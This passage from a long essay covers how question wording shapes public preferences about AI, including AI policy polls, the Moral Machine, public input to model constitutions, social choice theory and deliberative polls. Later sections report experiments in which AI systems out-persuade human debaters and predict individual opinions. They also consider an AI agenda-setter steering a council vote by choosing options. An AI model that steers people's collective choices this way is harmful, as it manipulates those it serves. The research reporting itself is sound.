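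In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new outline calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does and leave stronger ones in place. A majority preferred this kind of federal minimum in the Demand Progress poll. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But each candidate takes positions on many issues, so the election result doesn't show whether those voters wanted a federal minimum, a single national standard or fewer data centres.

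At the start of December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a conference where the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, wanted one national approach that companies could follow in all 50 states.

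If the federal law were a floor, courts or regulators would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but less thorough audits. A court that compared the two laws as packages could uphold the state's version if it thought the faster reports outweighed the weaker audits. A court that compared them clause by clause would keep the state's reporting rule and replace its audit rule with the federal one, so developers in that state would face a combination that neither legislature had passed.

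## How wording changes the values people want AI to have

Pollsters who study preemption ask who should write the rules for AI. Researchers and AI companies also ask people how an AI system should behave, and they sometimes build the answers into one. Two wordings of such a question can get different answers. If an engineer would build a different system for each wording, people may want one system and not the other. If the engineer would build the same system for both, the wording alone changed the answers.

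### The option the Moral Machine left out

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks them to choose between two possible accidents, deciding which group of victims to spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The victims differed in age, sex, social status and other features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered when visitors had to weigh it against the others. Visitors most strongly preferred to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also favoured people of high status and people who were crossing the road legally, and slightly favoured women and the physically fit.

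No visitor could say that a car should ignore such features. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. People in one group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse. People in the other group could also choose a car that treats men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save the women, but in the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer to all eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

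If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 85.6% of people would have saved the women when forced to choose and refused to choose by sex when allowed. These answers are consistent with ranking equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last. The forced question therefore recorded most people's second choice because it left out their first, much as TechNet's question about "50 individual states" left out the option that many voters may have liked best. The 87.7% figure shows how many people leaned towards saving women, but not how strongly. Sex made little difference in the Moral Machine, where it competed with age and the number of lives.

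In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill. The other also considered personal features, such as age and status. Nearly 90% chose the car that ignored personal features.

### The Moral Machine researchers' reply

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues argue that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, since every dilemma involved at least one other difference. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine features. Their argument is a good reason to believe that many visitors cared about age when they looked at the pictures, but it doesn't show that they wanted a car to act on it.

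Their other objection is that the first two options mention killing, but the equal-treatment option does not. They suggest that one could equally well write "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already given 843 Americans a less flattering version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. Both versions describe roughly the same car, so this looks like an effect of wording, although part of the drop may come from recruiting a different sample.

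An unpublished part of the Moral Machine also let people choose equal treatment. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each feature, such as age, with the young at one end, the old at the other and equal treatment in the middle. The final positions of 585,531 visitors confirmed the strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people who cross legally. For sex and fitness, the most common position was the middle, which matches the weak preferences in the original results. The results clearly differed only for status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

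Each slider started at an estimate based on that visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who left it alone repeated their forced answers. Awad and colleagues therefore also looked only at people who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern. But a starting point can still influence where people stop. The two methods still give different results on age, with about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's study wanting equal treatment of children and the elderly. Awad and colleagues accept that the methods may bring out different parts of people's unsettled preferences, which is close to Zaller's account of survey answers.

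The dispute matters more if engineers use the data. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a working system, built from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, that can choose among any set of possible accidents. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the experiment was meant to describe people's preferences, and that this use turns the data into a standard for what a machine ought to do. The results on status support the objection. A system that learned from the dilemmas would pick up a preference for saving high-status people, but the sliders suggest that many of the same visitors would reject it. Awad and colleagues themselves think people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on this bias.

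### What "equally" would tell a car to do

Equal treatment wins easily partly because it doesn't specify what the car would do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that when a car can stay on course or swerve, several rules that ignore personal features can lead to different people being killed.

| Rule | Three people ahead, one to the side | A woman ahead, a man to the side |
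|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | Three die | The woman dies |
| Choose at random | Two die on average | Each has an even chance |
| Save the most lives | One dies | No answer |

Although a car that stays on course doesn't give the woman an equal chance of surviving, it ignores her sex, which Paulo and colleagues call impartiality. Impartiality rules out certain reasons for a decision but doesn't determine the decision.

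Researchers asked people about choices between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. In different versions, the impartial option was a random choice, alternating between victims, or staying on course. People mostly preferred the impartial option, and they liked staying on course best, although several earlier researchers had suggested a random choice.

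In all three dilemmas the car would kill one person either way, so the result doesn't show that people want a car to stay on course towards a crowd. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that they don't, since the number of victims was the one feature most people wanted a car to consider. The 97.9% who chose to treat men and women equally clearly wanted the car to ignore sex, but an engineer would have to ask people a different question to learn when the car should swerve.

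### An AI project that might cause suffering

Survey researchers have also asked how companies should treat AI systems that might have feelings. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed American adults and AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, including pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view.

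In one experiment, about 1,300 people imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some also read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, others read that it had none, and the rest read nothing more. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The percentages below leave out people who were neutral or didn't know.

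| What people read about safeguards | Public: average | Public: support–oppose | AI researchers: average | AI researchers: support–oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 42–34 | 0.52 | 54–20 |
| None in place | −0.70 | 21–60 | −0.60 | 22–56 |
| In place | 0.25 | 48–30 | 0.54 | 56–18 |

People can consistently support a project with safeguards and oppose one without them, because the projects are different. The answers of people who were told nothing about safeguards are harder to interpret. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the public and the researchers, they found no difference in support between this group and people told that safeguards were in place. Those told nothing may have assumed that a company would take precautions, or they may not have thought about suffering. The description of the safeguards also mentioned pain, so merely mentioning it did not lower support.

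A company planning no safeguards could therefore commission this poll, leave them out of the question, and report that more of the public supported the project than opposed it. An opponent could mention the lack of safeguards and report opposition of almost three to one. Both would be reporting real answers, but only the opponent would have told people that the project had no safeguards.

Answers to some of the survey's other questions depended on who was supposed to act. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. When asked whether governments should ban it, 31% were in favour and 41% against. A person can think that companies shouldn't do something without wanting a law against it. The survey also found that 85% agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now. That question didn't specify whether the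 safeguards would protect people or AI systems, so the majority probably includes people who want quite different things.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

People disagree about what AI is as well as how to use it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyze 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of news articles and social media posts. They find that descriptions of AI as a passive tool still compete with descriptions of it as a humanlike "digital mind". Critics worry that the humanlike descriptions mislead people about what AI can do and who is responsible for it.

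Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this worry with 815 people in the United States. Anthropomorphic language attributes human qualities to something that isn't human. The researchers edited published articles about large language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots, and recommendation systems choose what people see on services such as Netflix. One version, for example, said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

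Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means that the data are three times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes one. When Hou and colleagues combined the articles on both kinds of system, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

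The evidence is weaker for language models alone. It favoured no effect on seven of the 13 outcomes and weakly supported an effect on one, views about teachers. It was inconclusive on the other five, including loss of control and how much blame the AI system itself deserves, two of the questions critics care about most.

Another 97 participants, included in the 815, read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. After a single reading session, they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but some of that drop may come from the questions, because the researchers asked different ones before and after the reading, always in the same order. The warnings did not noticeably change how participants divided responsibility for harm between users and developers.

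The comparison suggests that what an article claims about AI matters more than whether it describes AI as a person, at least after one sitting. It doesn't rule out small effects from years of reading about machines that think. The participants answered general questions about AI rather than choosing between rules for an AI system. A questionnaire that describes deleting a model as killing it might affect them more, because the word "killing" suggests a reason to object.

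### From public statements to a model's instructions

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, Anthropic's term for a set of principles for a language model. Anthropic trains models partly by having a model compare two possible answers and pick the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, gathered its principles on Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own.

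The organisers wrote the opening statements so that the first participants had something to vote on. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of only 30 to 40 votes per person. The opening statements showed participants what a statement should look like and which subjects belonged in the discussion. They also had more time to collect votes than statements submitted later.

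The organisers then removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and kept those that won broad agreement across the opinion groups Polis had identified. This left out questions that divided participants, such as whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. A model that follows the final text still has to respond when a user raises one of these questions.

Merging statements also changes their weight. Suppose the final list has 75 principles, one of which forbids bias, and each comparison in training uses one principle at random. The principle about bias would guide 1 comparison in 75, or 1.3%. If the organisers had instead kept ten participants' separate versions of it, those versions would guide 10 comparisons in 84, or 12%. Neither figure is obviously the right measure of how much the public cares about bias, so an editor who merges statements also sets the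 salience of the issues.

Finally, Anthropic reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two answers, typically beginning "Choose the response that". This can change what a rule means. For example, someone who writes that an AI should never give medical advice wants a prohibition, but an instruction to choose the response that gives less medical advice will still favour one of two answers that both give it.

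Anthropic estimated that the public constitution and its own shared about half of their ideas and values. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the participants' wording was kept, and few complete sentences can have survived the rewording. A model trained on the public text showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's text, and the two were about equally good at language and mathematics. But the texts differed in both ideas and wording, so we can't tell from this comparison what the wording contributed.

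OpenAI used a different method for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In a consultation it reported in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked sample answers to difficult requests and gave their reasons. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, looked for places where the two rankings disagreed, and drafted changes to address them, some of which it adopted. OpenAI supplied both the answers that participants ranked and the text of any new rule.

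Judging sample answers avoids some problems with abstract principles, because people can see what a rule would do. But people who rank four answers can't show that they wanted a fifth, which was also a problem with the Moral Machine. Two people can also prefer the same answer for different reasons, such as its caution or its brevity, so whoever turns the ranking into a rule has to decide which reason counts. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether different opening statements, sample answers or rewordings would have led to different rules.

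### How the format changes the ranking

People can agree with any number of statements, so a vote on each one separately can hide conflicts between them. Suppose 95 of 100 people agree that an AI should be honest and 85 agree that it should spare people's feelings, so honesty ranks first. When the same people then consider how the AI should answer an amateur poet who asks whether her poems are any good, 60 prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one, which puts kindness first. Both results are accurate, but a developer who read only the first would build a blunter chatbot than these people want.

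A choice between two answers reveals such conflicts but forces people to take a side. A full ranking gives more information but doesn't show whether the top answer is good or merely the least bad. If people write their own answers, they can propose something the designers never thought of. Somebody then has to group and summarise the answers, though, with the same freedom that Anthropic and its partner had when they merged statements.

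The Moral Machine gives the most direct evidence that format can change the ranking of values. Status ranked above fitness and sex in the dilemmas, but lost that advantage when the same visitors used sliders. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover (2023) found a similar effect when people judged language models' answers. They compared ratings, in which people score each answer on a scale, with direct choices between two answers. The preferences they inferred from the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. A model trained on direct choices also did better than one trained on ratings when judges compared answers directly, but not when judges scored them. The participants were judging answers to ordinary instructions, so the size of the effect may be different for moral questions.

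The format of a question can also change what people seem to expect. Dreksler and colleagues asked some members of the public how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by a given year, and the median answer for 2100 was 60%. They asked others in which year the probability would reach 90%, and the median answer was 2075. The second group couldn't answer "never", although the median respondent in the survey put a 25% chance on such AI never existing. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in when the probability would reach 50%, so the missing option mattered most for high probabilities.

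## Can collective preferences be measured without a frame?

The Moral Machine's dilemmas and sliders gave different results on status, and neither format was neutral. Concluding from cases like this that nobody can measure what a group wants treats three separate claims as one.

No question is free of framing, because a pollster has to choose the wording, the order and the list of options.

Some questions are still less slanted than others. YouGov's question giving the cases for and against an AI pause, for example, was less slanted than its question giving only the case for a pause.

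Some preferences may not change with the question. Someone who gives the same answer to ten differently slanted questions probably has a preference. Economists have worked out what we can learn from people whose answers stay the same and from people whose answers change.

### Choices that no frame reverses

Economists usually infer that a person prefers x to y if she chooses x when she could have had y. The inference fails if she chooses x under one frame and y under another. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) proposes a stricter rule, which counts x as better than y for her only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. A frame here means a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect her choice but that someone choosing on her behalf should ignore.

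This rule resolves some apparent contradictions. Most people in Bigman and Gray's study of self-driving cars would have saved the women when forced to choose, but not when they could pick equal treatment. These answers don't conflict because the two questions offered different options, and the rule gives each of these people a complete ranking.

A student might instead pick the sure programme when the disease problem describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths. That student has chosen each programme while the other was available, so the rule leaves the two unranked. The student may still think one is better, but the choices don't show which.

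Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps because they want a standard that never overrules a choice the person made. They prove that no other standard with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked. They also prove that the rankings never form a cycle, however erratic her choices are, as long as she would choose something from any list of options. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, and picks a when offered all three. Their standard then ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available.

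Each additional frame, or way of asking the question, can remove rankings under this rule but never add one, so a single confusing question may be enough to undo a preference that fifty clear ones support. The test for a group is even stricter, since it rejects an option only if the same alternative is better for every member under this rule. That test would settle almost nothing on an issue that divides people, even if wording had no effect.

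Bernheim and Rangel would let researchers discard a frame if there is evidence that people misunderstood their options under it. Suppose someone makes one choice when she hears the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learned that the room was too dark to read in, we would trust the first choice. In a poll, a follow-up question could provide such evidence by showing whether people took "a single national development policy" to mean that states could add nothing.

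They are more doubtful about two shortcuts. A researcher could ask people which frame they would rather choose under, but that question has a frame too, and there is no natural point at which to stop asking. The researcher could instead go by the answer that most frames produce, but this fails because anyone can add more frames. A pollster who wants x to win could write nine questions that favour x and one that favours y.

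When wording has little effect on people's stated opinions, the stricter rule gives nearly the same results as the ordinary method, so ordinary polls are good enough for those opinions. For opinions that depend more on wording, the rule mostly shows what we don't know.

### Counting the people a frame does not move

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires seeing the same person choose under every frame, but most polls ask each person once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to apply a similar idea to a whole group.

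Suppose a pollster splits a sample at random and asks one half a question that favours A and the other half a question that favours B. In the first half, 60% choose A, and in the second, 45% do. Assume that nobody would choose A only when the question favours B. Then 45% of the sample would choose A under either question, because that share chose A even when the question favoured B. Likewise, 40% would choose B under either question, because that share chose B even when the question favoured A. The remaining 15% would choose whichever option the question favours.

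Among the 85% who are consistent, A leads with 45 out of 85, or 53%. But in the whole group, 45% consistently choose A and 40% consistently choose the other option, so neither option wins a majority under both frames. The share that really prefers A is between 45% and 60%, and a majority prefers A only if more than a third of the frame-followers do.

To assign the 15%, we need an assumption about their preferences. The simplest is that people who follow the frame have, on average, the same preferences as people who don't. In that case about 8 of the 15 points go to A, and A wins with 53% of the whole group. Goldin and Reck warn that this assumption is likely to fail in many cases, because whatever makes people easy to sway, such as caring little about the result, may also affect which option they prefer. Some followers may have no preference to assign, like the woman with ten considerations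 about poverty. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who takes that view can limit the analysis to the consistent choosers.

They tested the method on employees of a large American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and when the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% took part. Assuming that nobody moved against the default, 63% would have made the same choice under both systems, and 78% of these preferred to join. But groups of employees who were less affected by the default were keener on the plan, so those who followed the default were probably less keen. Comparing employees of the same age, sex, race and pay gave an estimate of 71% for those who followed the default and 75% for everyone. A model in which people stay with the default when they have little at stake gave 69% for everyone. All these estimates give a majority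 for joining, but differences as large as those between them could change the winner in the A and B example.

The same arithmetic applies to two experiments from earlier sections, again assuming that nobody moved against the frame.

| Choice | Less favourable version | More favourable version | Follow the frame | Share among consistent choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the example | 45% | 60% | 15% | 53% |
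| Joining the pension plan | 49% | 86% | 37% | 78% |
| Restricting speeches against democracy | 54% | 75% | 21% | 68% |
| Pausing AI development | 58% | 61% | 3% | 60% |

For both the speeches and the pause, a majority of the whole group holds under both versions. The test was easier for the pause, though, because YouGov never tried a version that gave only the case against it. Researchers can show that a preference holds under the frames they tried, but not that it would hold under every frame.

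The method also requires both versions to describe the same choice. Goldin and Reck give the example of a person who chooses ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The season is not a frame, because it changes how much she enjoys each one. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not describe the same choice, and the rival polls on preemption certainly did not.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody moves against the frame. Some of the Swiss referendum voters probably did, as did people for whom Chong and Druckman's weak frames backfired. Without the assumption, the 60% and 45% figures could come from a group in which 5% always choose A, 55% follow the frame and 40% do the opposite. Real support for A could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Asking the same people both versions some weeks apart would help, although answering one version may affect how they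 answer the other.

Goldin and Reck also suggest learning about frame-followers by making some people harder to sway, for example by giving a random half of the sample more time. In their invented example, 75% of people are consistent at first, and 53% of these prefer an option. Under better conditions, 95% are consistent, and only 47% of these prefer it. The people who became consistent opposed the option by about three to one, so the original consistent choosers were a poor guide to everyone else. The method works only if the extra time makes people choose more carefully without changing what they prefer.

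### What deliberation changes

Supporters of deliberative forums, where people discuss an issue before giving an opinion, don't share that restriction. They expect discussion to change preferences and think the resulting preferences are better evidence of what a group wants. Mackie, in his survey of the replies to Riker, calls these supporters deliberative democrats.

Their answer to Riker concerns the pattern of preferences across a group. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. There is then a Condorcet winner and no majority cycle, as on a single issue dimension. The rankings of Ines, Tom and Ruth are not single-peaked, because the project in the middle of the line would have to be nobody's last choice, and each of the three projects is somebody's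 last choice.

In *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, the political theorist David Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. Dryzek and List (2003) argued more broadly, in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, that the theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite show which conditions make democratic decisions meaningful, and that deliberation can bring about those conditions.

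List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample and send its members a balanced briefing. The members then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, before answering the same questions again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues. List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. For the three councillors this share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.

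| Issues | Cases | Average change in the share fitting one line |
|---|---|---|
| Little discussed before (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing around New Haven) | 7 | +14.1 points |
| Somewhat discussed (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | +11.6 |
| Widely discussed (Australian republic, British monarchy, New Haven airport) | 3 | −0.6 |
| All | 13 | +10.1 |

On the little-discussed issues, the share rose from about 49% to 63%. It did not change on the well-known issues, which List and colleagues had expected because people had already argued about them for years.

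Agreement on a favourite option increased in only four of the 13 cases and fell slightly on average. Participants came closer to ordering the options along the same line, but they still preferred different positions on it.

The critic Jonathan Aldred suggested that people might copy the rankings of politicians they like. List and colleagues answer with a comparison based on factual quizzes. Among participants who knew the most at the end, the share whose rankings fit one line rose by 14.7 points, compared with 5.2 points among those who knew the least. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain everything. However, a quiz only roughly measures how carefully people thought, and some high scorers knew a lot before they arrived.

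The weekend's discussion also changed the Condorcet winner in eight of the 13 cases. Either the discussion changed what the group wanted, or the first rankings did not show what the group wanted and an ordinary poll would have picked the wrong winner in most cases. We can't tell which from the figures, because that depends on whether we think a group's considered view is its real one.

In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, Fishkin (2025) makes larger claims for the method, including that it can reduce polarisation and deepen people's judgement. He runs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford and was one of the researchers on the study of 13 issues.

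### Who chooses the line

Deliberative democrats often explain these results by "meta-agreement", in which people agree on what the issue is about, place the options in the same order on that dimension, and then choose according to their own values. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that this may be even more demanding than agreement on the options themselves, and a poor fit for a society in which people hold different values.

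One of their examples concerns religious schools, which a government could ban, allow as private schools, or pay for. These options form a line if the issue is how widely religious education is available. But a parent who cares most about equality between rich and poor families may dislike private schools most, because only the rich could afford them, and prefer either a ban or public funding. Private schools are in the middle of the line, so her ranking doesn't fit it. To join the meta-agreement, she would have to set aside her main concern.

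The objection is stronger against the theory than against the data. List and colleagues measured whether people's rankings fit a line, and people can fit the same line for different reasons. The ten-point rise therefore doesn't prove that anyone agreed on what the issue was about. It also doesn't show how many of the people whose rankings didn't fit had a good reason, as this parent did.

The briefing raises a more practical problem. In List and colleagues' explanation, participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive, so they come to see the choice as cost against the environment. A briefing that sets out those facts largely chooses the dimension for them. In effect, it gives everyone the same emphasis frame, whether a person or an AI system writes it. Balanced arguments don't remove this influence, just as the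 balanced debate in Ben's city left out the cost of policing.

The Deliberative Polls can't show how large this influence was, because everyone in a given poll worked from the same balanced materials. An experiment within the New Haven poll changed which issue people discussed first. It suggests that most of the effect came from the weekend rather than the weeks before it, but it didn't test a different briefing. Researchers could write two briefings, one built around cost and the environment and the other perhaps around local control, and give each to a random half of the participants. If the two halves ended up arranging the options along different lines, the briefing had set the dimension.

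### Safeguards in question design

The simplest safeguard is split-sample wording, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of a question. It provides the figures that Goldin and Reck's method needs, but the pollster should report both results, not just their average. Suppose a referendum needs 60% to pass, and support is 72% under one wording and 46% under the other. If officials print each wording on half of the ballots, the measure gets 59% and fails. Yet of the 74 voters in every hundred who would vote the same way under either wording, 46 support it, or 62%. Averaging counts half of the other 26, who follow the wording, on each side, which pulls the result towards 50%.

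Split samples are also less precise. A pollster who splits 2,000 respondents into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about six points between them, and will often miss a smaller one. Two wordings that lean the same way will produce similar results, which gives false reassurance that neither is biased.

Opposed sides can prevent that by each writing a version of the questions for half of the sample, with identical options. The two results then give a range that neither side can easily dismiss. This is better than making them negotiate one neutral wording, which hides how much the answer depends on the words. Fishkin's team asked a group of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals for a Deliberative Poll on reforms to American democracy, according to an article in the journal *Democracy*. One of the proposals was deliberative polling itself,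 which suggests that even a politically balanced panel may share some enthusiasms.

The deeper weakness is that two opponents can leave out the same option, as TechNet and the Institute for Family Studies did with the federal minimum that won in Demand Progress's poll. Letting participants write options would probably have fixed this, since someone would have thought of an option that popular. But someone still has to merge and trim the suggestions, as with Anthropic's public constitution. A long list is also hard to vote on, since eight options make 28 pairs, and the more options there are, the harder it is to arrange them along one line that fits everyone's rankings.

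Publishing every version deals with a different abuse. A sponsor could test five wordings, find support of 45%, 48%, 52%, 55% and 60%, and announce only the last. The announcement would mislead even though all five polls were conducted honestly. If polling firms had to release every wording they tried, along with the order of the questions, readers could see that support varied with the wording and fell below half in some versions. The rule would have exposed the omission in TechNet's November press release, but it can't show how people would have answered a question that nobody asked.

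Together, these four safeguards would make polls much harder to slant. Split samples with questions written by opposing sides are the most cost-effective. Options written by participants matter most on new issues, where the sides haven't yet worked out the choices.

### When every question is fair

Riker could accept all of this and still deny that a group has a will to measure, because even his imagined Zeus, who knows everyone's true tastes, could not determine what the group wants.

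If researchers asked Ines, Tom and Ruth to compare each pair of projects under every wording anyone could think of, and nobody ever changed an answer, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank all three projects for each councillor. Goldin and Reck's method would have no frame-dependent choosers whose preferences it must infer. Majority voting over the three projects would still produce a cycle.

Deliberation makes such a cycle less likely but can't rule it out unless everyone's ranking fits the line. In a town of 100 voters, 49 might share Ines's ranking, 49 Tom's and 2 Ruth's. With the library in the middle, 98 of them fit a single line, but the park still beats the library by 51 to 49, the library beats the road by 98 to 2, and the road beats the park by 51 to 49.

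Riker's critics can reply that this cycle is fragile. If Ruth's two allies stayed home, the park would tie with both the library and the road, and the library would still beat the road by 98 to 0. The researchers would also have learned that the town's voters are almost evenly split between the park and the library, and that nearly all of them would rather have a library than a road. They could publish all three margins, but the council would still need a rule for choosing what to build, and whoever set the order of the votes could get any of the three.

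## Can AI systems restructure collective choices?

The chair who sets the agenda for Ines, Tom and Ruth could hand the job to an AI system. The system would be acting as a heresthetician if it helped one project win by choosing the options, ordering the votes, naming the issue, or deciding which consideration to raise with which councillor. For example, if it left the park off the list of projects, the library would beat the road by two votes to one without any councillor changing their ranking. Convincing Tom that the road was better than the library would be persuasion, because it would change his ranking.

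### What the persuasion experiments measure

Most experiments on AI and political opinion measure persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person who argued for the stance, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

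The human debaters had chosen the ten stances by vote to suit their strengths. Choosing the question is a heresthetic move, so the experimenters gave that move to the humans before measuring the arguing.

One of their results does bear on heresthetic. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that making more claims raises the chance of hitting the argument a person is most receptive to. Magnuson had to find the one reason that would move his colleagues, whereas a chatbot can try dozens. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, even though it still made about 12 claims to their four or five. The AI's advantage seems to have come from covering more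 considerations rather than choosing better ones.

### Knowledge, invention and timing

A heresthetician has to know what other people prefer, think of an option or issue that divides them, and raise it at the right moment.

AI systems have improved most clearly at the first task. In an August 2024 pilot for a later version of *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could predict individual opinions. A hundred Americans wrote about abortion and rated five statements from 0 to 6 for how well each captured their view. GPT-4o read each person's answers and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. It was off by 0.93 points on average. When a person had rated two statements differently, it put them in the right order 87.4% of the time.

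That accuracy is less useful in a small body than it sounds. To steer the three councillors, a chair needs nine comparisons between projects. If the model got each one right 87.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only 30% of the time. Errors matter less in a large electorate. If 60% of voters prefer A to B and the model is wrong about one voter in eight on each side, it will predict 57.5% for A and still name the right winner. Errors that mostly favor one option could reverse the prediction. Developers have reason to worry about such errors because language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

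Fish's participants also spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey, and few campaigns know that much about a voter. Models did less well in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared people's ratings of policy summaries with the ratings that general-purpose models gave after reading each person's opinion. The correlations never exceeded 0.4. Politicians leave more of a record. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Kreutner and colleagues simulated votes in the European Parliament with a weighted F1 score of 0.793, on a scale of accuracy from 0 to 1. The same review describes simulations of the 2024 American election that predicted the right winner but gave unstable results.

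The evidence on invention comes from systems that look for agreement. Fish and colleagues had their model write statements for groups of four participants and compared them with the participants' own. In 79% of groups, the lowest rating in the group was higher for the best of four machine-written statements than for any human-written one, though the ratings were the model's own predictions. A campaign looking for a wedge issue could use the same method, drafting many statements and predicting who would like each one, to find one that splits its opponents instead. Neither Fish and colleagues nor the other researchers discussed here tried this.

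There is least evidence on timing. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Late messages have less time to fade, and a system that writes 300 words in a second could send thousands of different ones on the last day before a vote. A rival could do the same, which shortens the time a surprise goes unanswered. Nobody in these experiments had to recognise an opportune moment, as Gouverneur Morris did when he saw that Rutledge's motion had reopened an old quarrel.

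### A mediator that writes the options

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system much closer to Riker's subject. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and rational discussion leads to agreement. It works in five steps:

1. About five people privately write short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
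2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show the group.
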